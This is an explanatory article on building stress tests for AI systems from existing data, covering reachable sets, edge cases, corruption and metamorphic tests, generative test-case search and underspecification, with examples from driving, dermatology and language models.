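# Stress tests built from existing data and the edge cases they cannot cover

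## Stress tests, edge cases and coverage

A stress test of an AI system uses conditions deliberately chosen to be harder or stranger than ordinary use. Engineers run them on driving systems, medical software, language models and forecasting models. Because collecting new data is slow and expensive, they often build the test cases from data they already have.

Suppose a tester wants to check a driverless car's vision system and has 1,000 daylight photographs of city streets. A program makes three altered copies of each photograph, one with fog, one with blur and one with noise (the random speckle of a poor sensor), which gives 3,000 new images. Each original photograph is a *seed*, an existing item of data that the tester turns into test cases. Fog, blur and noise are *transformations*, rules for turning a seed into a new case. This is a *data-driven stress test* because the tester selects,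 alters or generates every case from existing data.

None of the 1,000 photographs shows a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Nor do any of the 3,000 altered images, because fog, blur and noise change how a scene looks but not what it contains. Switching each effect on or off in every combination gives eight versions of each photograph, or 8,000 images in all, and none of those shows such an officer. The *reachable set* is all the test cases that the available seeds and permitted transformations can produce, and here it includes no images of an officer directing traffic. The tester could write another transformation that pastes officers into street scenes, but would have to think of officers first.

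The events at that junction form a *scenario*, a sequence of situations and actions that includes what the tested system does. The officer raises a hand, the car brakes or fails to brake, and the officer's next move depends on what the car did. A still photograph shows only one instant of this sequence. The scenario is also an *edge case*, a rare or extreme scenario that the system may meet in use and may handle badly. Some engineers use "edge case" only for a single condition at its extreme and "corner case" for several extremes at once, though writers on machine learning use both terms loosely. The scene here is uncommon, but the light is good, the road is dry, and nothing an instrument could measure about the officer is extreme.

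Whether the omission matters depends on the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. A truck that never leaves a fenced quarry may never need to obey a traffic officer, but a car for city streets must, so a test without this case leaves out something the car is supposed to handle.

Every test also needs a *test oracle*, which decides whether the system's response is correct. The tester can reuse the old labels for the foggy images, because a red light still means stop in fog, at least until the fog is so thick that no driver could see the light. The old labels don't work when an officer waves traffic through a red light, because the officer overrides the light and the label "red light, stop" is wrong.

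*Coverage* is the share of a stated list or space of conditions that a test suite has exercised. The tester has 100% coverage of the list "fog, blur, noise", but adding "officer directing traffic" to the list lowers coverage to 75% without any change to the images.

### What held-out testing measures

Most machine learning tests are not designed to be hard. Developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same distribution, meaning they contain the same mix of situations in roughly the same proportions. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The score estimates how often the model will be right on further data with that mix. It also reveals overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on anything else.

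A model's test score is an average, so rare situations have little effect on it. If situations of type *k* make up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the test data, and the model's accuracy on them is *a<sub>k</sub>*, then overall accuracy is the sum of *w<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub>* over all types. For example, if five of 10,000 test images show a traffic officer, a model that misreads all five and gets 95 other images wrong scores 99%. Correcting all five errors raises the score to only 99.05%, a change that is easy to miss. At the same rate, a smaller test set of 1,000 randomly sampled images has about a 61% chance of containing no officers at all.

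In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) centred their criticism of prevailing practice on this equal weighting. They pointed out that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%. Equal weighting also ignores context, so a stop-sign detector is penalised equally for a miss whether or not a pedestrian is in the picture. It ignores severity too, so mistaking a person for an animal counts as much as mistaking a cat for a dog.

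Rostamzadeh and colleagues' criticism extended beyond the i.i.d. test. By 2021 many researchers were already testing models on data that differed from the training data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues welcomed that work but thought it kept the basic fault, because the tester still reports an error rate over a reference distribution, even though the distribution has changed. That rate doesn't show which items failed, whether the failures have something in common, or what harm each would do. They noted that evaluation had once been broader. In 1986 Giovanni Guida and Giancarlo Mauri described testing a language system on a random sample and also on a second set, made up of many rewordings of the same sentence. A tester would now build a very similar set from seeds and a rewording transformation. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggested that the field narrowed to held-out scores as a side effect of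 the success of statistical language processing in the 1990s.

Their remedy comes from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests, which are small checks of one piece of code against failures they have listed. They recommended writing test cases for the corner cases of each task, prioritizing by severity, testing the model in combination with other components, and publishing records of what developers had tested. The paper is a short position piece without experiments, so it gives no estimate of how often deployed systems fail in the tail, though its critique of averages does not depend on one. Their hope for practices that could provide "strong, reliable, and transparent guarantees" is less well supported, because hand-written tests check only the cases that testers think of, and a tester may never think of the officer.

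A more modest fix is to report results by subgroup as well as on average. China's medical-device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), asks makers of black-box algorithms to report how performance varies with factors such as the scanner, its settings and the type of disease. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, cite software for detecting narrowed coronary arteries. Its evaluators used data from 45 hospitals and split the results by sex, age, region, scanner brand and number of detector rows. This reveals poor performance in a subgroup that the average would hide, but only if the data include that subgroup.

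### Three meanings of "unseen"

Much confusion about what tests cover comes from the word "unseen", which has at least three meanings in this field.

In held-out testing, it means *absent from training*. The developers did not train the model on this photograph, though they may have trained it on thousands of similar ones, perhaps including one of the same street taken a minute earlier. The 3,000 altered street images meet this weak condition as long as the developers kept them out of the training data.

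"Unseen" can also mean *absent from the tester's data*, as with the traffic officer. The tester knows that officers sometimes direct traffic, but no image in the collection shows it. Someone can close a gap like this by photographing real examples, staging the scene or adding the case to a test plan. Until then, the tester has no evidence of whether the system handles traffic officers correctly. If another company trained the model, its training data may have included many of them.

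The third meaning is *not imagined by anyone*. Nobody can give a current example, and past ones look obvious in hindsight. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mention Meltdown, a security flaw in computer processors that researchers described in 2018, as a "black swan" of the kind that average-case testing misses. A test plan written ten years earlier could hardly have included it. The tester can at least write down what is missing in the case of the officer, but can't list scenarios that no one has thought of, and so has nothing to calculate coverage against.

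These meanings are not neat subsets of one another. A large archive of dashboard video may contain a scene that no engineer imagined, and a tester may find it by sampling. A transformation can also expose a surprising failure in a familiar scene, as when a slight blur makes a system miss pedestrians. Data-driven tests can therefore find new scenes and failures, but they cannot by themselves supply a scenario that is neither in the seeds nor something the transformations can produce.

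### Two uses of "stress test"

The term "stress test" is not settled either. An influential usage comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Underspecification means that many different models do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, so the held-out score gives no reason to choose one over another. Stress tests are a way to tell such models apart. The paper describes three kinds: stratified tests, which score a model separately on subgroups of a dataset; shifted tests, in which the test data differ from the training data in a specific way; and contrastive tests, which check how the output responds to a particular change in the input. Stratified tests only select from existing data, contrastive tests typically alter it, and shifted tests may do either or use newly collected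 data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, still gives the same list.

Other writers use the term more narrowly, some for collected data and others for altered or generated data. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022), stress tests are examples collected from different distributions. For COMPAS, a tool American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, that would mean cases from other cities, states or countries. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) starts with a clean record of past values and the future values to be predicted, then applies a "failure operator" with stated parameters to produce the stressed version. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) applies the term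 to medical images altered to imitate a change of scanner. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) also includes generated data, and traces recent work to GASTeN, a program that creates realistic synthetic images that a given classifier labels with low confidence.

Chinese medical-device review marks this difference with two terms. Under the NMPA's 2022 guideline, according to Liu and Yu, a "stress test" measures performance on rare or special *real* samples to find the limits of the algorithm's ability to generalise. An "adversarial test" concerns robustness and uses samples that the tester makes by perturbing data or with a generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks, one of which learns to produce fakes that the other cannot detect). By these definitions, the foggy street images would be an adversarial test, and a set of real photographs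 of traffic officers would be a stress test.

The guideline asks for both tests only "if applicable". Liu and Yu checked the public review summary of an approved breast-ultrasound product against the guideline. Under verification, they listed sensitivity, specificity, repeatability and an analysis of influencing factors, but neither kind of test. The tests may still have been done, since the summary is shorter than the manufacturer's submission.

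*深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点* (roughly, "key review points for deep-learning decision-support medical device software"), the review document that the 2022 guideline replaced, allowed manufacturers to enlarge small groups in their training data with flipped, rotated or rescaled copies. It advised against doing so in test sets and required any manufacturer that did to analyse the risks. It was stricter about third-party databases that could be used to validate a product. Their case mix had to follow the epidemiology of the disease, and they could not contain such copies, although they could include a suitable proportion of adversarial samples for checking robustness. These rules show why a regulator might want to keep altered data apart. Extra copies of the same scans distort the case mix, and with it any estimate of how the product will perform on real patients. Adversarial samples don't have to be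 typical, because they are used only to reveal weaknesses.

A report that a system "passed stress testing" means little unless the reader knows where the test cases came from. Rare real samples can include content that altered copies of ordinary samples lack. Altered copies let the tester control the severity of the condition being tested and keep everything else fixed. Both methods are data-driven when the tester selects or creates the cases from existing data. Selecting real samples is equivalent to applying a transformation that changes nothing.

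### What a pass and a failure establish

Here *D* is the set of all scenarios in the operational design domain, *R* is the reachable set, and *T* is the set of cases in *R* that the tester actually runs. A single failure in *T* proves that the system can fail, provided the case is fair and the oracle is right. If every case in *T* passes, the tester has learned that the system handled *T*. Extending that result to the rest of *R* requires a further argument, for example that *T* was a random sample of *R*, or that light fog is no harder than the heavy fog already tested. Extending it to the part of *D* outside *R* requires a different kind of argument, because the tester could not have run any case there. Data-driven stress tests can therefore reveal failures, including unexpected ones, but they cannot show that none remain outside the reachable set.

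No finite test, even one that uses a thousand new photographs, can prove the absence of failures. But someone who keeps photographing city streets will eventually meet a traffic officer, while adding fog to the same 1,000 photographs will never introduce one, whether the program produces 3,000 images or three million.

A better objection is that systems that cope with fog, blur and noise may tend to cope with unfamiliar scenes in general. If so, a pass would be informative well beyond *R*. Whether they do is an empirical question, and even if they do, a pass would at most support a forecast with some error rate, without establishing how the car behaves when the officer raises a hand.

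## How stress tests are made from existing data

There are five main ways to build a stress test from existing data. A tester can add a disturbance, such as fog in street photographs; pick out hard items already in the data; edit an item so that the correct answer stays the same or changes in a known way; generate new items from a model of the data; or replay a recording with some details changed. The more a new case differs from the original, the harder it usually is to know what the system should do with it.

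### Selecting hard subgroups

The simplest method is D'Amour and colleagues' stratified test, in which the tester groups labelled data by an attribute such as scanner brand or time of day. The existing labels supply the correct answers, and the test reveals errors concentrated in one group.

Somebody has to choose the attribute, and may choose the wrong one. "Slice discovery" programs look for weak subgroups automatically. They convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. They then group the images and look for groups in which the tested model makes many errors. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) explains that some of these programs take the embeddings from the tested model's own inner layers, while others use a separately trained model. The choice matters because a model that can't tell traffic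 officers from pedestrians may give them similar numbers, and the officers would then never form a separate group.

*Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* describes a related method for forecasts, called MAST, which its developers tried on 49,794 monthly time series. They held back the last 12 months of each series, measured a forecasting model's error on those months, and summarised the earlier months with statistics such as trend and entropy. A second model then learned which statistics tend to precede a large error. Large errors are rare, so MAST creates extra examples for the second model by interpolating between the statistics of known bad cases. The forecasting model never has to predict these artificial examples. They help the second model recognise kinds of difficulty already in the data.

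### Corrupting or perturbing items

In a corruption test, the tester degrades labelled items and keeps their labels. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) is a benchmark for medical models that answer questions about scans or outline structures in them. It uses 12 basic alterations. Three add noise, six degrade the image (through brightness, contrast, compression, pixelation and two kinds of blur), and three rotate, rescale or shift it. It also imitates faults specific to each of eight types of imaging.

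Severity is hard to standardise because blur and noise have no common unit, so the *MedFM-Robust* program searches for the setting at which an altered image reaches a target level of similarity to the original. Some alterations never reach the most severe level. Two altered images can also be equally similar to their originals but differ in medical value, because a little noise in the wrong place may hide a small fracture that would stay visible after a large change in brightness.

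These tests find sensitivity to image quality, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) simulated the grain of CT scans taken at lower radiation doses. On clean scans of 52 patients from an outside dataset, one classifier had an AUC of 0.47. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) With simulated noise, the AUC rose to between 0.64 and 0.75. The paper warns against concluding that lower doses help. The classifier had already failed on the new dataset, and the noise showed only how strongly its output depends on the general character of the image.

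### A worked example: photographs of skin lesions

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested skin cancer classifiers on both selected and altered images. Each classifier estimated the probability that a photographed lesion was melanoma, a dangerous cancer, rather than a nevus, an ordinary mole.

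The researchers built four models with the same network design but different training images. They trained Model A on all the images, Model B only on dermoscopic ones (close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument), Model C only on ordinary photographs, and Model D only on ordinary photographs taken at a veterans' clinic in San Francisco. They tested the models on seven sets of images. Three were public collections of hand-picked, high-quality pictures, and the other four came from routine care at the veterans' medical centre and the University of California, San Francisco. Dermatologists had judged the images in three of the seven sets, and on those the models did as well as the dermatologists or better by the usual measures.

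The researchers then rotated and flipped the pictures and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes don't affect whether a lesion is cancerous, so the original diagnosis was still correct. To turn probabilities into decisions, they set a threshold at which the model would catch the same share of melanomas as dermatologists did. Depending on the test set, the alterations produced a false positive or false negative for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. In one set of 101 lesions that doctors had referred for remote diagnosis, Model A's decision changed for 16.

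These percentages count a lesion if the model got even one of its altered copies wrong, so 22% is not the share of altered pictures that it got wrong, and testing more angles can only raise the figure. Most of the changes in probability were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points across the three sets that dermatologists had judged, so many of the reversals probably involved lesions that already scored close to the threshold. Even then, crossing the threshold can mean that a patient gets a biopsy instead of reassurance.

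The result surprised the researchers because they had included rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of images in the training data. They suggested that training can include only some of the infinitely many possible versions of an image. Averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each test image did not improve the model's ability to separate melanomas from moles.

Clinics don't rotate photographs by computer, but their staff often photograph a lesion several times in one visit. Young and colleagues could therefore use the same data to test Model A on unaltered photographs. In the remote-diagnosis set, Model A gave conflicting decisions for 24 (30%) of the 79 lesions with repeat photographs.

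The study also tested the models' confidence. Model A's results on earlier data implied it would be right 90.7% of the time on the remote-diagnosis set, but it was right 77.2% of the time. The researchers then gave it 1,650 images of two other skin conditions, actinic keratosis and seborrhoeic keratosis, which were absent from its training data. Model A was about as confident on these images as on melanomas, though a good classifier would have been unsure. A version of the model that could decline to answer did no better at recognising unfamiliar diseases.

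The patients were mostly older and white, and the researchers had too few images to check performance on darker skin. They also built the classifiers themselves, so the percentages don't apply directly to any commercial product. The study does show that a classifier can match dermatologists on standard test sets and still change its decision when the image is rotated.

Later results in medicine vary by system. *A deep learning approach for automated scoring of the Rey–Osterrieth complex figure* describes a program that scores a drawing used to assess memory. The program's accuracy fell only under extreme and unrealistic changes to the drawings, and training on altered copies made it much more robust to rotation and perspective. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) ran five stress tests on models that interpret medical text and images. The changes included removing an image, reformatting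 a question and altering the distracting answers. Models with similar leaderboard scores responded very differently to these tests.

### Changing an item so that the answer is known

Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, can work without the labelled seed that corruption tests usually need. The tester states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, then judges the outputs by that relationship instead of by a label. Language researchers often call such checks behavioural tests.

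In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

*R<sub>i</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ *R<sub>o</sub>*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *f* is the system, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the seed and *x*<sub>2</sub> is the new case. If the inputs are related by *R<sub>i</sub>*, the outputs must be related by *R<sub>o</sub>*. For example, if *x*<sub>2</sub> is a paraphrase of *x*<sub>1</sub>, the two answers should be the same. In one test, GPT-4 had to classify whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original pair and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The tester could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing which.

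Other relations require the answer to change. Adding "not" to a yes-or-no question should reverse the answer, and adding a cheerful sentence to a review should make its rating more positive. If a model correctly extracts from a text that Anna employs Ben, swapping the names in the query should give the inverse relation, that Ben is employed by Anna.

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 such relations from 44 of them. They programmed 36 into a tool called LLMorph and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation, and the rate for individual relations reached 80%, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later overview from the same group. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

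Some violations are false alarms rather than errors by the model. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real errors. If that share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be about 11%. The false alarms occurred mostly because language is ambiguous, so a program that replaces a word with a supposed synonym may change the meaning of the sentence. *LLMORPH* (2026), a short paper on the tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A tester can therefore keep the reliable relations and drop the rest.

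Metamorphic tests also miss consistent errors, because a model passes if it gives the same wrong answer to a question and its paraphrase. Tests with human-written labels found more faults overall in Cho and colleagues' experiments, although the metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled tests missed.

In radiology, the same approach can expose a model that gets the right answer by relying on spurious clues. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, trained a program to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans and then erased the pancreas from the scans. A program that had learned to recognise the cancer should fail on these altered scans. They also subtracted neighbouring slices of each scan from one another, which removed the anatomy and left mostly scanner noise that cannot support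 a diagnosis. Their program looked successful in many of the tests but was relying on spurious clues. The training data contained many such clues because the healthy scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and the cancer scans from General Electric ones.

### Generating new items from a model of the data

A generative model learns from existing data to produce new items that resemble them, and a tester can steer it towards hard cases. *GASTeN* (Cunha, Soares and colleagues, 2023) does this for image classifiers that choose between two classes. It uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into an image. The generator learns by reducing a loss, *L*<sub>GAN</sub>, which is low when its images pass as real. After a period of this ordinary training, GASTeN adds the classifier under test, *C*, and the generator's loss becomes:

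*L* = *L*<sub>GAN</sub> + *α* · |*C*(*G*(*z*)) − 0.5|

*C*(*G*(*z*)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to one of the two classes. The second term is zero when the classifier is exactly undecided, so the generator learns to make images that look real and leave the classifier unsure. The weight *α* sets the balance between the two aims.

The aims of realism and closeness to the boundary between classes conflict. Cunha and colleagues, working with handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, found it hard to get images that achieved both. When Gomes and colleagues used GASTeN on 15 combinations of classifier and image set, they had to discard an average of 86% of the images because the classifier's confidence was too high. In *GASTeNv2*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues changed the network's architecture. For one classifier that separates fives from threes, the number of usable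 images rose from about 1,600 to 4,600 in every 10,000, but the images became less realistic. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones, went from about 12 to 25. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues also replaced the second term of the loss with one based on (*C*(*G*(*z*)) − 0.5)²/2*σ*², where a larger *σ* allows images further from the boundary. This gave similar results but more control.

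An image halfway between a five and a three has no correct label, so a classifier should have low confidence in either one. GASTeN selects for this low confidence, so it shows where a classifier is uncertain but does not target confident mistakes. The images can still be useful. For one classifier of sevens and ones, all the typical borderline images that Gomes and colleagues picked out lacked part of the seven's top stroke, which suggested that the classifier had not learned this feature well.

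*Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, by Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, tests models for overconfidence on ambiguous images. The team trained a generator against the average output of 50 classifiers, then showed its images to other models, which should also be unsure. Across digits, clothing and chest X-rays, the model ConvNext was on average 3% more accurate than another model, ViT, on ordinary images, but about 10 percentage points more overconfident on the ambiguous ones. The classifiers' average is a weaker standard for the right answer than a diagnosis, because an average of 0.5 can mean either that all 50 are unsure or that half are certain of one answer and half of the other.

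In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues searched directly for images that a classifier would get wrong. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. They trained it on about 39,000 photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. Each code consisted of 16 numbers, which captured features such as brightness and size. To make a test case, the program picks a type of sign and a random code. It then adjusts the code in up to 20 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and never moves any of the 16 numbers by more than a fixed amount. Finally, it turns the code back into an image, for which the correct answer is the sign type chosen at the start.

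Random codes without the search made one traffic-sign classifier fail 7.8% of the time, and the search raised this to 75.9%, a tenfold increase. A better traffic-sign classifier went from 1.7% to 44.2%, a 25-fold increase. The largest increase, 75-fold, was for a classifier of handwritten digits, which went from 0.32% to 23.9%. These ratios measure how efficiently the program finds failures, not how often a classifier would fail on the road, and they are largest where failures are rare without the search. One weakness of the oracle is that it counts an image as a failure even when the sign is too distorted for any person to read.

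The results by sign type may be more useful to an engineer. The search made the first classifier fail on 99.9% of "bicycles crossing" images but only 2.6% of "no entry" images. Failures tended to be more common for types with few training photographs. The approach did not work on CIFAR-100, a more varied collection of 100 kinds of object, because the autoencoder produced only blurred pictures.

Medical researchers have used image generators to imitate a change of scanner. The generator in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* encodes a patient's X-ray, replaces the recorded scanner type with another and rebuilds the image. This keeps the anatomy largely intact, so the original label still applies, as it does in a corruption test. On chest X-rays and mammograms, simple changes such as blur and contrast often understated the effect of a real change of scanner, and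 the generated images usually estimated it more accurately. The generator first had to be trained on images from the new scanners.

### Replaying recordings with altered details

The first four methods mostly produce single items, whereas a recording preserves a sequence. The tester replays the log of a real drive to the driving system with one detail changed, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb half a second earlier. For a chatbot, the tester might take a saved conversation, change the age the user gave in the first message, and ask the model for its next reply.

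The correct answer may come from what the human driver did, from a rule such as keeping a safe distance, or from a reviewer who reads the reply. Replay can expose failures that a single image or question cannot, such as braking too late or forgetting an allergy the user mentioned ten messages earlier.

Replay is limited because a recording doesn't react to the system being tested. If the tested car brakes where the original driver kept going, the recorded car behind will drive through it in the simulation. In a conversation, the user's next recorded message responds to a reply that the new model never gave. Replay is therefore most reliable for the first decision after the altered detail. After that, the tester needs simulated road users or conversation partners that respond to the system.

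### The case for data-driven tests

Speth and colleagues argue that tests built from data can find defects that experts overlook, because the search does not depend on an engineer's theory of what might go wrong. To check the search, they planted a fault in a classifier by mislabelling training images that had bright borders. The search then found a large group of failures that matched the fault. It found no group in the original classifier that matched as closely.

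This experiment is good evidence that the search can recover a fault without a description of it, but weaker evidence about experts, because none took part. The researchers also chose a fault they knew the autoencoder could represent. They recommend their method as an addition to expert-designed tests, and the experiment doesn't support a stronger recommendation.

The more ordinary advantages, such as efficiency, are easier to demonstrate. Speth and colleagues' program generated 86,000 test images in about seven minutes on a desktop computer, and LLMorph needs only two or three calls to a language model for each seed. The human work takes the most effort, as the 937 hand-checked violations show. *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions* (Gomes, 2026) lists costly implementation among the limitations of stress testing, along with the risk that synthetic data introduce biases.

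Developers can also run the same cases on every new version of a model to see what has improved or broken. If the test set is supposed to give an unbiased score, however, repeated use can bias it, because developers gradually fit their models to the test set. For this reason the US Food and Drug Administration discourages repeated use of test data for computer-aided diagnosis. Mahmood and colleagues point out that their sanity tests can run on development data alone, so a team can reject a bad model early and save its independent data for models that pass.

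Altered data also allow controlled comparisons, because two copies of one image can differ in a single respect. Images from a new hospital may differ from the old ones in patients, cameras and diseases, so a drop in accuracy has many possible causes. Mahmood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Winkler and colleagues tested a skin cancer classifier on images of lesions with and without hand-drawn ink marks. The estimated probability of cancer rose when the marks were present, suggesting that the ink caused the increase.

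Finally, the correct answers are often already known. Each lesion in Young and colleagues' main test sets had a final diagnosis, which also applied to every rotated or brightened copy. A tester who photographs new lesions has to wait for doctors to diagnose them.

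## Why altered data leaves some scenarios out of reach

A driverless car's camera will never capture exactly the same image that was used in a test. A test on a foggy photograph is therefore useful only if its result also holds for scenes that look nearly the same, and any account of what a test suite covers has to include those similar scenes.

Let *x* be a seed and *t* a permitted transformation, which may consist of several alterations in a row. Around each test case *t*(*x*) lies a neighbourhood *N*(*t*(*x*)), the set of inputs for which the tester assumes that the result holds. From here on, the reachable set *R* includes these neighbourhoods:

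*R* = the union of *N*(*t*(*x*)) over all seeds *x* and all permitted transformations *t*

Testers can easily overestimate the size of the neighbourhood, the range of similar inputs to which a test result applies. Young and colleagues' skin cancer classifier often changed its decision between photographs of the same lesion, so its answer for one photograph was a poor guide to its answer for another. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a neighbourhood in which the answer cannot change, but testers usually have to rely on judgement.

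How far *R* extends depends on the method. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, warn that pixel-editing programs may stay "confined within regions reachable from the seeds". Image generators can go further. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, point out that a generator can blend learned features in ways its training data do not contain. Generators have limits too, and testers often add more. For example, to avoid unrealistic images, Maryam and colleagues' search program keeps the numbers it feeds to a generator within the range observed during training.

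Gomes uses "stress region" for the situations in which a model does not behave as expected. To test a model there, someone first has to define a kind of stress and then find or create examples of it. Gomes warns that a poor definition can miss failures when part of the stress region lies outside *R*.

### The risk that the tests do not measure

Let *P*(*R*) be the probability that a situation the system meets in use falls inside *R*, and let *r<sub>R</sub>* be the system's failure rate there. The total probability of failure is then:

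*P*(failure) = *P*(*R*) · *r<sub>R</sub>* + *P*(not *R*) · *r*<sub>not *R*</sub>

The tester can estimate *r<sub>R</sub>* from the tests by weighting each case by how often it occurs in use. The tests provide no estimate of *r*<sub>not *R*</sub>, because every case comes from inside *R*. They also don't show how large *P*(not *R*) is, because that depends on what happens in the streets.

Suppose *r<sub>R</sub>* is 0.001 and one situation in 50 lies outside *R*, so *P*(not *R*) is 0.02. The first term is 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The failure rate outside *R* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the second term lies between 0 and 0.02. The total is therefore between 0.00098 and 0.02098, and the highest value is more than 21 times the lowest.

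| Failure rate inside *R* | Probability of being outside *R* | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00098 | 0.02098 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.000098 | 0.020098 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000998 | 0.002998 |

Removing every failure inside *R* lowers the highest total by less than 5%, while enlarging *R* so that only one situation in 500 falls outside it lowers that total by about 86%.

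The highest total is pessimistic, since few systems fail in every unfamiliar situation. If the failure rate outside *R* were ten times the rate inside, the total would be only 0.00118. Testers may have good reasons to expect a ratio like that, but they need evidence from outside *R* to support it.

### Two models with the same verdict

Suppose two driving systems respond identically to every input in *R*, but outside *R* one stops for a traffic officer and the other drives on. Every case the tester can run lies in *R*, so any verdict based on the systems' outputs will be the same for both, no matter how many cases the tester runs.

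This argument does not show that training ever produces such a pair. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues, explains how it can happen, starting with a simple forecast. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people, *I*, changes at the rate:

d*I*/d*t* = *βsI* − *I*/*D*

Here *s* is the share of the population still susceptible, *β* is the rate of transmission, and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic *s* is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early case counts determine this difference but not *β* and *D* separately.

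For example, infections that grow at a rate of 0.1 per day double about once a week. A model with *β* = 0.15 and *D* = 20 and one with *β* = 0.6 and *D* = 2 both have this growth rate. Both fit the early counts, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first model and about 1.5% in the second. Adding noise to the early counts would not show which model is right, because the altered counts still come from the period when the two agree. Medical data on how long patients stay infectious would distinguish them.

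D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large neural networks. They trained each network several times on the same data and changed little except the *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the network's starting values. (This is unrelated to the seeds from which testers make cases.) They checked that the resulting models did about equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests on all of them.

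One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Their accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on the held-out photographs did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. When the brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

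The researchers also used ObjectNet, a set of new photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies of ResNet-50 classified 51% of these images differently, on average, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same categories. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, BiT, were more accurate, but their answers also differed much more often on ObjectNet.

For language, the team trained BERT from five random seeds and adapted each version 20 times to each of several tasks, which gave 100 models per task. On the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The team then tested the models on sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to a person described by profession, and measured how closely each model's preferences followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to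 0.51, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others that were about as accurate.

The medical results were more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied between skin types, but chance could account for most of that variation, except possibly for one skin type (*p* = 0.03).

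These experiments match the argument about two driving systems only approximately, because the models had similar average scores but did not agree on every held-out item. Several of the stress tests also used altered data, and they revealed differences that the held-out scores had not shown, which counts in favour of such tests. But across 100 BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores on different stress tests correlated only weakly, except for some pairs aimed at the same weakness. Scores on a test built on antonyms (words with opposite meanings), for instance, were almost no help in predicting how a model would handle numbers.

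Later research suggests that model size matters. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models at successive stages of training. The models' predictions diverged after an early period of agreement, and only the larger models slowly converged again. The models agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, so larger models may disagree less overall but still disagree most on unusual material.

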